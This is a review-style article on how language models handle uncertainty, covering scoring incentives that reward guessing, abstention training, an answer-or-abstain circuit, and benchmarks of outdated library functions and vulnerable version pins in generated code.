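Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

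In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how this could happen. They gave four leading models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of one point for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 points per hundred questions.

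The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. Without the safeguard, this raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 at a penalty of 1, so the model could abstain more sensibly when the question included the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. People rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the model has to estimate how much an error would matter.

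### Training with and without a penalty

If the argument about incentives is right, a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers will stop abstaining. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions came from Natural Questions, which Lewis and colleagues used to compare retrieval with closed-book answering.

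| Reward during training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only an instruction to abstain when uncertain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |

Both rewards had the predicted effect. Without a penalty, the model stopped abstaining. With a penalty of 1, it abstained from more than half the questions and gave about a quarter as many wrong answers.

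The penalty also lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model. Accuracy fell even further for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained from 83 percent of the questions and answered 12 percent correctly. Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the training method, which rewards a reply for being better than the others to the same question. Early in training, when a set of replies included abstentions, the rest were mostly wrong, so abstaining kept scoring higher before the model had learned to find more right answers.

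KARL, a proposed remedy, rewards abstention only if none of the model's attempts at a question is right. Training aims mainly for accuracy at first and adds the full rule later. With this method, Llama got 42.7 percent of questions right and 16.7 percent wrong, a net score (right minus wrong) of 26. The net score was 23 with the fixed penalty and 13 with no penalty.

The experiment used small models and short questions, and large developers do not publish the exact rewards they use. It does establish that the reward can change how often a model guesses. It also makes GPT-5's frequent guessing on AA-Omniscience, despite an instruction not to guess, less surprising, because Llama abstained only 6 percent of the time when given the same kind of instruction without training.

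### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Training leaves the model with some internal way of choosing whether to answer or abstain. In 2025 work on its Claude models, Anthropic looked for this mechanism in features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person. By Anthropic's account, the model declines by default when asked about a name, but features for known entities suppress this default. The mechanism misfires when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model then starts to answer and completes the answer with something plausible.

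If recognition works like this, models should abstain more readily when a name is completely unfamiliar. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were given 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed to answer "NA". GPT-5 rejected 97.5 percent of the names, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent on AA-Omniscience, where the people, laws and programs are real. The two tests also differ in many other ways, so the contrast only suggests an explanation. Not all models recognise that a name is unfamiliar, either. Llama 3.2 3B classified 92 percent of the invented microbes as though they existed.

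A question about the default number of trees in scikit-learn 0.20 would be a hard case for this kind of mechanism. The library, the tool and the setting all have familiar names, so the names would give the model no reason to decline, even though it may lack the value for that release.

### The circuit behind answering or abstaining

Name recognition cannot explain why a model answers a question that its internal state marks as unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in the first set are ones to which nobody has a definite answer. Those in the second are about a passage that does not contain the answer, and those in the third require several documents, one of which is missing.

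They measured the model's preference from its token scores just before the first word of its reply. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the researchers treated all the others as beginning an answer. They defined

margin = highest score for an answering token − highest score for an abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model's highest-scoring answering token scores above its highest-scoring abstaining token. In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining token.

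The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time. Yet the margin was zero or higher for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, so the models still favored answering them.

The next step was to find which parts of the network produce the margin. The network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a sublayer that processes each token separately. The outputs of these components add up, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions.

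Nguyen and colleagues gave every component a dial that could reduce its output. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with a pressure to turn every dial up and once with a pressure to turn every dial down. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure. The researchers labelled components that stayed on despite the downward pressure commitment-promoting, and those that stayed off despite the upward pressure abstention-promoting. Together these two groups form the *commit-abstain circuit*, which made up about 5 percent of the components in a typical model.

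The components that push a model toward answering tend to come earlier in the network. Even when a model correctly abstained, its preference for answering kept growing through roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, then dropped sharply. When it answered but should have abstained, the correction came later and was too weak.

Components inside the models were amplified to test whether they influence the choice to answer or decline. When those that promote abstention were made up to three times as strong, the models answered 20 percent of the unanswerable questions, down from 30 percent. But they also declined 42 percent of the answerable ones, up from 32 percent. The models became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

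The labels slightly oversimplify what the components do. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made the models answer questions from which they had abstained, although the label implies that they should have abstained more. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that these components also help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, an ability the models largely lose without them.

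The strongest evidence that models fail to use information they contain comes from a small classifier that the researchers trained on the circuit's separate contributions. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did, and it declined only 13 percent of the answerable questions. The network contained the information but lost some of it when it added the contributions together.

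Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that have no answer, or none in the documents supplied. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which AA-Omniscience measures. A model may have a usable signal that nobody can know next year's election result, but a much weaker one that its own memory of a software default is unreliable. The researchers also tested the classifier on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but these are probably still far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

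### Memory and search are different tests

An assistant that recognises the limits of its memory can search instead of abstaining. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published separate scores for the two abilities. In the memory test the models worked closed-book, and in the search test they could all use the same search engine. Three of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

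| Model | Memory | Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 21.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 0.7 |

The two tests use different questions, so the last column does not show how much search adds. The memory test has 2,104 questions about single facts that appear in Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of a chemical. Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five models with published weights had all failed to answer. The 1,884 search questions often require several steps. One requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

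The difference therefore mixes the effect of search with the difficulty of two unrelated sets of questions, so neither Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.7 points nor Claude's 42.6 points measures how much search helped. Measuring that would require putting the same questions to the same model with search turned off and then on. Cheng and colleagues mention one such comparison, made with earlier Gemini models on one group of the search questions. Accuracy was 30 percent without search and 38 percent with it. The eight-point gain is modest, but those questions were hard to look up and the models are now old.

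The memory test also measured how often each model declined to answer. GPT-5 declined 13 percent of the questions and the smaller GPT-5 mini declined 68 percent. GPT-5 mini got only 16 percent right from memory, but 68 percent right on the search test. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that can answer little from memory, but abstain when they lack the answer, may suit systems with search, because the software can use an abstention as a signal to look something up. A confident guess gives no such signal to the software or the reader.

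## Programming libraries whose functions change between releases

A software library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. Its *API* (application programming interface) is the set of functions and parameters it offers. Developers change the API between releases, but many projects keep an old release for years because upgrading means finding and rewriting every affected call. An assistant that writes code for such a project can make an *anachronistic error*, an answer that is right for another release but wrong for the one asked about.

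The 60–40 mixture of training texts showed, with invented numbers, how this could happen. Several groups of researchers have measured how often it does.

### Deprecated functions

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has renamed its function for least-squares problems twice. In August 2019 its developers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, meaning they advised against using the old function and planned to remove it. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

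Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 calls to these functions in public code. They gave seven models the code before each call and had them write the next line.

The models used the old function in 70 to 90 percent of their relevant calls when the programmer had used it, but in only 9 to 18 percent when the programmer had used the new one. The surrounding code explains most of this difference, because old and new calls tend to appear alongside different variable names and functions.

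A relevant call is one to either the deprecated function or its replacement, and the models made one in only 9 to 23 percent of cases. Counting all its output, GPT-3.5 used the deprecated function about 10 percent of the time after old code and 2.5 percent after new code.

Using a deprecated function is sometimes correct. A project that still runs PyTorch 1.8, for example, needs `torch.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues did not tell the models which release a project used, so their rates measure how readily models continue old code in an old style. Measuring how often models choose a function from the wrong release requires knowing the right answer for each release.

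### Tracking functions through 29 releases

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) worked out those answers in *LibEvoBench* for PyTorch and for NumPy and SciPy, two libraries for numerical and scientific computing. They read the dependency files of about 70,000 public projects to see which releases people use, and kept ten releases of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy. Many of the projects used releases well behind the latest one.

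For each release, the researchers took the list of functions from the official documentation. They also installed the release and ran a program that listed every function and its parameters. They counted a function as present only if it appeared in both lists, because neither is reliable alone. For example, PyTorch has had `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but it was missing from the documentation until July 2024. The researchers set aside the 3.4 percent of cases in which they could not reconcile the two lists.

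The resulting table has a row for every function and a column for every release. A function is *stable* if its signature, meaning its name and list of parameters, is the same in all the releases covered, and *evolving* if the signature changed or the developers added or removed the function. Between 33 and 71 percent of functions are evolving, depending on the library.

Cipollone and colleagues used the table to write and grade about 124,000 questions of three kinds. In code completion, the model fills in a missing call in code from a real project. In identification, it names a function from its description. For example, one question describes an inverse fast Hankel transform in SciPy 1.7 and expects `ifht`. In signature recall, the model is given a function's name and a release and must list all the parameters from memory.

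Identification and signature recall always name the release. Code completion has four levels, which differ in what the model sees besides the code:

- Level 0 adds nothing.
- Level 1 adds a description of the missing function, without its name or any mention of a release.
- Level 2 adds the release to that description, in a comment such as "requires: torch==2.2".
- Level 3 gives the function's name and the release but no description, and grades the parameters instead of the name.

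A program grades every answer by looking it up in the table, so nobody has to judge what kind of mistake the model made:

| Class | If the answer is a function | If the answer is a parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It is the expected function. | The function has it in this release. |
| Invalid | It exists in this release but is not the expected function. | (not used) |
| Anachronistic | It exists only in other releases. | The function has it only in other releases. |
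| Unknown | It exists in none of the releases. | The function has it in none of the releases. |

"Invalid" is a confusing name, because an invalid function is a real one that the program can call. It may even work correctly and still be marked invalid, because the grading accepts only the function the original programmer used.

### Stable and evolving scores

Each overall score combines the accuracy of function names and the accuracy of parameters. The share kept is the evolving score as a percentage of the stable score.

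| Model | Stable | Evolving | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 85.9% |

The two best models keep over 93 percent of their stable score, so they handle most changed functions about as well as unchanged ones. The gap has also narrowed, from 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.2 for GPT-5.5. Cipollone and colleagues published these results in June 2026, and models released since then may well have narrowed the gap further.

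The averages combine old and new releases, but the gap between stable and evolving functions was much wider in the newest releases. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest release, and 24.8 points lower in the newest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points. Scores on stable functions barely changed. The same pattern appeared in Django, Transformers and aiohttp, although these libraries had shorter histories and fewer changes.

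The end of a model's training data explains part of the decline, but the decline starts with earlier releases. Cipollone and colleagues compared the release dates with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data stops. Among models whose cutoff fell between two of the releases, the evolving score dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the test, and their gaps still grow towards the newest ones.

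Cipollone and colleagues conclude that a model's performance on a release depends on how much code for that release had accumulated by the time of training. People keep writing code for a release for years after it comes out, so code for a release from just before the cutoff is still rare in the training text. Model size didn't remove the pattern. The larger of the three Qwen3.5 models (35, 122 and 397 billion parameters) scored higher throughout, but all three declined almost in parallel.

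This explanation doesn't settle whether the models confuse releases or lack the newer facts. A function recently added to PyTorch has had little time to appear in public code, so it is rare in that code as well as new to the library. The classes of error help to distinguish these two causes.

### Names from nowhere, parameters from other releases

Models hardly ever gave a function from the wrong release. Such functions made up between 0 and 1.1 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, depending on the library and task. Most of its mistakes were real functions other than the expected one. Weaker models often invented functions. When GPT-5.1 had to identify evolving PyTorch functions, 34.2 percent of its answers existed in no release and 0.4 percent came from the wrong release.

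For function names, these figures do not support Cipollone and colleagues' claim that confusion between releases, rather than fabrication, drives the losses. The researchers also warn that the low anachronistic rate does not prove knowledge, because an unsure model tends to fall back on a common function that exists in most releases.

Confusion between releases is much clearer in the parameters. When models recalled function signatures that had changed, generally 6 to 14 percent of the parameters they listed belonged to another release. The best models had lower rates, at 3.7 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.0 to 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

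On PyTorch, newer models have shed invented parameters faster than anachronistic ones:

| Parameters listed for changed PyTorch functions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Anachronistic | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Unknown | 27.0% | 6.5% |

Parameters from another release made up 30 percent of GPT-4.1's wrong parameters and 49 percent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's errors are therefore harder to spot, because someone who searches the web for a parameter from another release will find real documentation for it. NumPy and SciPy do not show the same shift. Some "unknown" parameters may be legitimate, because certain functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list.

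Few of these errors reach ordinary code. At level 3 of code completion, where the model writes a call instead of reciting a signature, 0.6 to 2.6 percent of parameters were anachronistic. Models seem to write only the parameters to which they assign the highest probability. Still, at GPT-5.5's rate for PyTorch, 1.5 percent, about half of programs that pass 50 parameters to functions with changed signatures would contain at least one anachronistic parameter, if the errors are independent.

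The count also misses some outdated knowledge. Suppose a function has five parameters and a later release adds a sixth. A model that always lists the original five gets an F1 score of 10/11, or 0.91, for the later release. The lookup marks all five parameters as correct and none as anachronistic, even though the model gave the old signature.

The count omits changed default values because the grading compares only parameter names. If the test included scikit-learn, a model would lose no marks for wrongly giving `n_estimators` a default of 10 in release 0.22.

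### Does naming the release help?

Adding a description of the missing function (the step from level 0 to level 1) raised code completion accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description gives the programmer's goal, but the researchers removed any phrases about the release, so this gain is not evidence that documentation prevents anachronistic errors.

Adding the release at level 2 brought no further gain. Cipollone and colleagues therefore call current models "version-oblivious".

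The overall result only weakly supports that, because 82 to 85 percent of the functions in the code-completion task have the same names and parameters in every release. A release number cannot improve answers about those functions. If 15 percent of the questions were about functions that change, and the release number raised accuracy on those by 6 points, the overall score would rise by only 0.9 points.

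But the appendices of *LibEvoBench* score evolving functions separately, and naming the release helps only a little there too, so including stable functions in the overall scores did not mask a large improvement. Across twelve models, naming the release changed accuracy on PyTorch and NumPy by between −3.1 and +2.1 points. It helped in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and the average gain was about 0.6 points.

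A more serious limitation is that Level 2 grades only the function's name, and many evolving functions kept their name while their parameters changed. For those functions too, the release number cannot change the right answer. The release number matters most for parameters, but every question graded on parameters includes it, so there are no scores without it for comparison. High scores on evolving functions do not show that a model uses the release number, since a model that gave the same five parameters for every release would still score 0.91 after the change.

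"Version-oblivious" is thus a fair description of how models choose functions, but whether it also describes how they choose parameters is untested. Cipollone and colleagues report that models do change some of their answers when given the release number, but without becoming much more accurate.

In the main experiments, the models had to answer without first reasoning at length. The researchers repeated the PyTorch questions on three models with reasoning switched on. The table shows how many points the release number added on evolving functions in these repeated tests.

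| Model | Gain without reasoning | Gain with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Reasoning helped all three models make a little more use of the release. It also raised their scores overall, with slightly larger gains for evolving functions than for stable ones. But GPT-5.1's gap in the newest PyTorch release shrank only from 24.8 to 21.7 points. Reasoning can help a model use what its weights contain about a release, but it cannot supply a signature missing from them.

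### Wrong calls that run

Code with an anachronistic error often gives an assistant no sign that it should look up the signature.

If a model uses a familiar function instead of a newer one, and the installed release still offers it, Python runs it. If a model leaves out a new parameter, the library uses the parameter's default value. In both cases the program finishes, perhaps with a worse result than the programmer wanted. A changed default can also go unnoticed, as when someone expects a random forest in scikit-learn 0.19 to have 100 trees by default and it has 10.

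People who read the code have the same difficulty. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) manually classified 6,701 misused functions and parameters in generated code. They gave little weight to the category for outdated use because a short piece of code seldom shows which release it is for.

Cipollone and colleagues tested whether a model would look things up unprompted. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for all 16,444 PyTorch completions at level 2, with reasoning enabled. Every question named the release, and the model never searched. The instruction to output only the missing code may have contributed. The researchers did not test complete coding agents, which can also inspect the installed library and run tests, so the results do not show how often an anachronistic error would survive in such a system.

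Other errors caused by library changes stop the program at once. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to use LangChain, a fast-changing library, to write a program that answers questions about a PDF file. The model chose suitable components, but LangChain's developers had since moved some of them, and three of the lines that load them used the old locations, so the program could not start.

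Majdoub and colleagues examined 100 generated files for LangChain and similar libraries and found loading errors in 84. That rate is higher than it would be for libraries in general, because the researchers chose libraries that change often. Of the 228 errors, 110 were wrong locations or outdated ways of loading a library, both of which a new release can cause. Most of the others were missing lines or invented names.

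Software can act on an error message. The researchers built a system that retrieves current documentation, checks the generated code and sends any problems back to the model. In a further test on 300 tasks, it reduced library-related errors by 38 to 55 percent, depending on the model. Such a system is less useful when a faulty call produces no error message.

### Running the code in the named release

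*LibEvoBench* checks names against a table and never runs the code. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) has 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries, and runs each solution in the release that the problem names. A solution counts only if it passes tests the model has not seen. Most of the releases date from 2021 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training.

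One problem is to compute the logarithm of the cumulative normal distribution in PyTorch 1.9. Misra and colleagues note that PyTorch's function for this, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, first appeared in release 1.11. A correct solution for 1.9 has to use another library, such as SciPy. In a problem about the web library Flask 3.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a setting that the developers had removed in that release, and the program stopped with an error.

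The test also catches outdated code that a programmer might not notice. For a chart in release 0.13 of the plotting library seaborn, GPT-4o mini set the width of a smoothing curve with `bw`, a parameter the developers had deprecated. The solution failed because Misra and colleagues had written a check for that parameter.

The best models in the 2025 version, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) later tested Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 55.2 percent. The same model scored 78.5 on evolving functions in *LibEvoBench*. *GitChameleon 2.0* is harder because every problem depends on a documented change and the whole solution has to work. But some failures are ordinary programming mistakes, and Misra and colleagues did not run the problems without a release number, so the scores do not show how many failures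 come from confusing releases.

The models did worst on functions that were new in a release, solving 25 to 50 percent of those problems. They did best on functions whose behaviour had changed, solving 55 to 65 percent. This again suggests that much of the difficulty comes from rare facts, as well as from mixing up common ones.

Misra and colleagues also gave the models documentation through a RAG system that searched 536 pages and supplied the three best matches. With it, GPT-4.1 solved 58.5 percent of the problems, up from 48.5 percent. They stress that over 40 percent remained unsolved even with the documentation, but the search found only about half of the relevant pages, so the model often lacked the page it needed.

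Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, removed the search step by putting the right documentation in the question. They tested 11 older models on 270 changes that library developers made after the models were trained. With only a short note about the change, about 75 percent of the answers made some attempt to follow it, and 43 percent of those attempts ran. The full documentation raised these figures to 93 and 66 percent. Changes to existing functions, such as new or renamed parameters, were the hardest, and 58 percent of attempts at these ran.

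Letting a model search the web did not reliably improve its results on *GitChameleon 2.0*. As an agent with a search tool, GPT-4o solved between 24 and 34 percent of the problems, compared with 49 percent without tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 45 percent either way. The agents worked in several steps and the plain models in one, so the search results may not have caused GPT-4o's lower score. When GPT-4o could also run its code, it solved up to 50 percent.

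The largest gains came from showing a model its failures. Misra and colleagues gave each model one visible test per problem and, if its solution failed, let it read the error message and try again. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the hidden tests from 44 to 68 percent. Its score on the visible tests reached 79 percent, so at least 11 percent of its final programs passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

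## The version numbers that models write into code

In most of the tests in the previous section, the model received a release and had to write code to match. A program also has to specify the library releases it needs, and a model that writes the program often chooses those too. Python projects usually list them in a file called `requirements.txt`. The line `requests==2.31.0` *pins* the web library requests, so the installer accepts only release 2.31.0. If the line is just `requests`, the installer normally takes the newest release. A pin also fixes how the library behaves, including defaults such as the number of trees in a random forest.

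*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose these numbers. This is a different team from the one that studied deprecated functions. Their test, PinTrace, has 1,000 questions posted on the programming site Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025, covering 267 Python libraries. Ten models answered every question closed-book, so unless the question mentioned a release, the number came from parametric memory or was a guess.

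### Two prompts and four checks

Both prompts asked for code with release numbers. One asked for each number in a comment beside the import, as in `import cv2 # version==4.8.0`, and the other asked for the numbers in a separate `requirements.txt`. Most models supplied them far more often in comments. GPT-5.4 gave a number for 95 percent of library mentions in comments and 6 percent in the file. Across the ten models, the rates ranged from 27 to 95 percent in comments and from 6 to 59 percent in files. Only the small model Qwen3-30B gave more numbers in the file.

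Wang and colleagues then made four checks:

1. **Existence.** They looked up each release in PyPI, the public index of Python packages.
2. **Known vulnerabilities.** They compared it with OSV, a public database of security flaws.
3. **Installation.** They installed the libraries together under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, a program that looks for calls the installed releases do not support.
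4. **Execution.** Stack Overflow questions come without tests, so for this check the models also solved 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that has them.

When a model gave no version number, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026, so some of their results describe releases that no model specified.

### OpenCV 4.8.0

With the comment prompt, 79 to 91 percent of the releases existed, depending on the model. These figures include the filled-in releases, which nearly always exist, so the percentages overstate the performance of models that often left out the number. In 2,757 of the 2,998 failed look-ups, the number followed the library's usual pattern, but its developers had never published that release. In the rest, the package name was wrong, such as `scikit_learn` instead of `scikit-learn`.

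Three models invented the same version number for the Python package of OpenCV, an image-processing library. According to OpenCV's page on PyPI, the package's maintainers add a fourth part to OpenCV's own three-part number to mark their revisions, which gives numbers such as 4.8.0.76. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0` 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote it 14 times, but the package has no such release.

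The number 4.8.0 looks right because it is the OpenCV part of the real version number, and three-part version numbers are very common in Python. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common pattern displaces a rare exception, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Models from different developers dropped the same part, so the cause is probably in text they all learned from.

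A wildcard would have avoided the error. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *what is a version specifier* explains that `==` normally matches one exact release but also accepts a wildcard, so `opencv-python==4.8.0.*` would have matched 4.8.0.76. Without the wildcard, the installer reports that it cannot find the release, so the programmer at least learns that the number is wrong.

### Releases from 2023

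The releases that do exist tend to be old. For each model, Wang and colleagues compared the median publication date of the releases it named with the model's knowledge cutoff. The lag ranged from 9 months for Kimi K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B.

These two models favoured releases of almost the same age, with medians of July and June 2023. Their lags differ because Kimi's cutoff is April 2024 and Qwen's is January 2026. The researchers got these cutoffs by asking the models, because the developers had not published them, so both ends of the range depend on the models' own memory. The evidence for a lag does not depend on these two cutoffs alone, because GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is published, had a lag of about 16 months.

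Wang and colleagues give the same explanation that Cipollone and colleagues gave for functions, which is that text about a release keeps accumulating for years. The models also agreed closely on which old release to use. Of all the version numbers they gave for the requests library, which has more than 50 releases, 75 percent were 2.31.0. If a release that models often choose has a security flaw, the flaw spreads to a large share of the programs they write with that library.

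### Cryptography 41.0.3

The release `cryptography==41.0.3` installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities. In August 2023, OSV's *pyca/cryptography's wheels include vulnerable OpenSSL* (2023) warned that releases up to 41.0.2 contained a flawed copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, so installing 41.0.3 was good advice at the time. Seven weeks later, OSV's *Vulnerable OpenSSL included in cryptography wheels* (2023) extended the warning to 41.0.3 because of newly found flaws. Text written between the two warnings may still recommend 41.0.3, and a model can learn that recommendation without the later warning.

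With the comment prompt, 37 to 56 percent of PinTrace tasks involved at least one release with a known vulnerability. In the database, 63 to 75 percent of these releases were rated high or critical in severity. For each model, 72 to 91 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before its cutoff, so its training data could have included most of them.

The filled-in releases inflate the first range. Wang and colleagues list Django 6.0.1, a release of a popular web framework, as the most common vulnerable choice, with 400 uses across all ten models. Django (2026) published it on 6 January 2026, after the cutoffs of at least nine of the models. The ten include GPT-5.4, which Wang and colleagues report never named a release newer than its cutoff. Most of the 400 uses therefore seem to be cases where the researchers filled in the release themselves. Django 6.0.2 fixed six security flaws in 6.0.1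 four weeks later, according to its release notes.

This substitution can explain at most 115 of GPT-5.4's 462 vulnerable tasks, because the model left out the number in about 115 of 2,387 library mentions. In at least 347 of the 1,000 tasks, the model must have named a vulnerable release itself. With the file prompt, where nearly all of its releases were filled in, 28 percent of tasks were vulnerable, which is roughly the rate for installing the newest release of everything. With GPT-5.4's own numbers, the rate was 46 percent.

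These rates are also higher than they would be for libraries in general, because Wang and colleagues only included libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. A flaw in a library does not always expose a program to attack, since the program may never use the affected part.

### Installing and running the code

With the comment prompt, 20 to 63 percent of the PinTrace answers installed and passed the type checker. With the file prompt, where the researchers filled in many of the releases, 45 to 67 percent did. The difference was much larger for most models when Wang and colleagues ran the BigCodeBench tests. "Never ran" means the program stopped before the first test, usually because the libraries did not install.

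| Model (724 tasks) | File: passed | File: never ran | Comments: passed | Comments: never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 347 | 5 | 352 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 372 | 10 | 132 | 446 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 221 | 238 | 113 | 482 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 353 | 25 | 53 | 611 |

GPT-5.4 did equally well with both prompts, so stating a release in comments does not necessarily break a program. Each of the other nine models passed fewer than 20 percent of the tasks with the comment prompt.

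The pinned releases often conflicted because one library required a different release of another. Many others were too old for the test's Python version, 3.12, which dropped distutils, a module that some older packages need during installation. When the researchers repeated the BigCodeBench test with Python 3.10, 88 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers installed and passed the type checker, compared with 22 percent under 3.12. Many of the pins were therefore right for an older Python, which makes them similar to anachronistic errors.

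MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest on the PinTrace tasks, at 20 percent, but 337 of its 803 failures came from invalid Python code rather than version numbers.

### Swapping in neighbouring releases

To test whether the version numbers caused the installation failures, Wang and colleagues left the code unchanged and replaced only the failing releases. They tried up to three earlier and three later releases of each library, with at most 40 combinations per task. They used only answers in which no library had a known vulnerability, so that safety would not affect the comparison.

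Across all ten models, 746 of the 1,657 failed tasks, or 45 percent, could then be installed. The share ranged from 17 to 55 percent depending on the model. In 526 of those 746 tasks, the code also passed the type checker.

In those 746 tasks, neither the code nor the choice of libraries was the obstacle, because both stayed the same. The other 911 remain unexplained. Some may have needed a release more than three steps away, and others may have had a different problem. GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures to repair and the lowest rate of success, so its remaining failures were probably harder to repair. The experiment also cannot show why a model chose a particular version number.

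### An instruction, a list and retrieved documentation

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies with the comment prompt. The first was an instruction to avoid releases with known vulnerabilities. The second was a list that gave, for each library in the task, the newest release without a known vulnerability, or the release with the fewest if all had some. The third combined the list with retrieval, in which a search program picked the 20 function signatures that best matched the words of the question and added them to the prompt. The table shows unweighted averages over the ten models. The first column covers the Stack Overflow questions, and the other two cover BigCodeBench.

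| Prompt | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Installs and passes type checker | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 32.3% | 15.1% |
| With safety instruction | 49.7% | 41.3% | 20.7% |
| With list of releases | 19.2% | 88.3% | 43.6% |
| With list and retrieved signatures | 18.9% | 89.0% | 43.2% |

The instruction made almost no difference to safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of vulnerable tasks rose from 50.5 to 54.8 percent. But the instruction did affect what the models wrote, because Claude's pass rate on the tests rose from 7 to 24 percent and Kimi K2.5's from 14 to 29 percent. The models may have switched to newer releases that were easier to install but no safer.

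According to Wang and colleagues, the models cannot connect a release number to its vulnerability records while they write. The form of those records probably makes this harder. For example, the September warning about cryptography gives a range, 2.5 to 41.0.3, so it does not list most of the affected releases by number, while a tutorial that recommends one of them names it. Instructing a model to be careful gives it no information about which releases are affected.

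The list did supply that information, and the models mostly copied it. But the fall to 19 percent is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers made the list from the same database they used for grading. A newly discovered flaw could make any release on the list unsafe the next day, as happened to cryptography 41.0.3.

Some vulnerable releases remained because about 9 percent of the libraries had no release free of known vulnerabilities, and because the models also used libraries that were not on the list and chose releases of those from memory.

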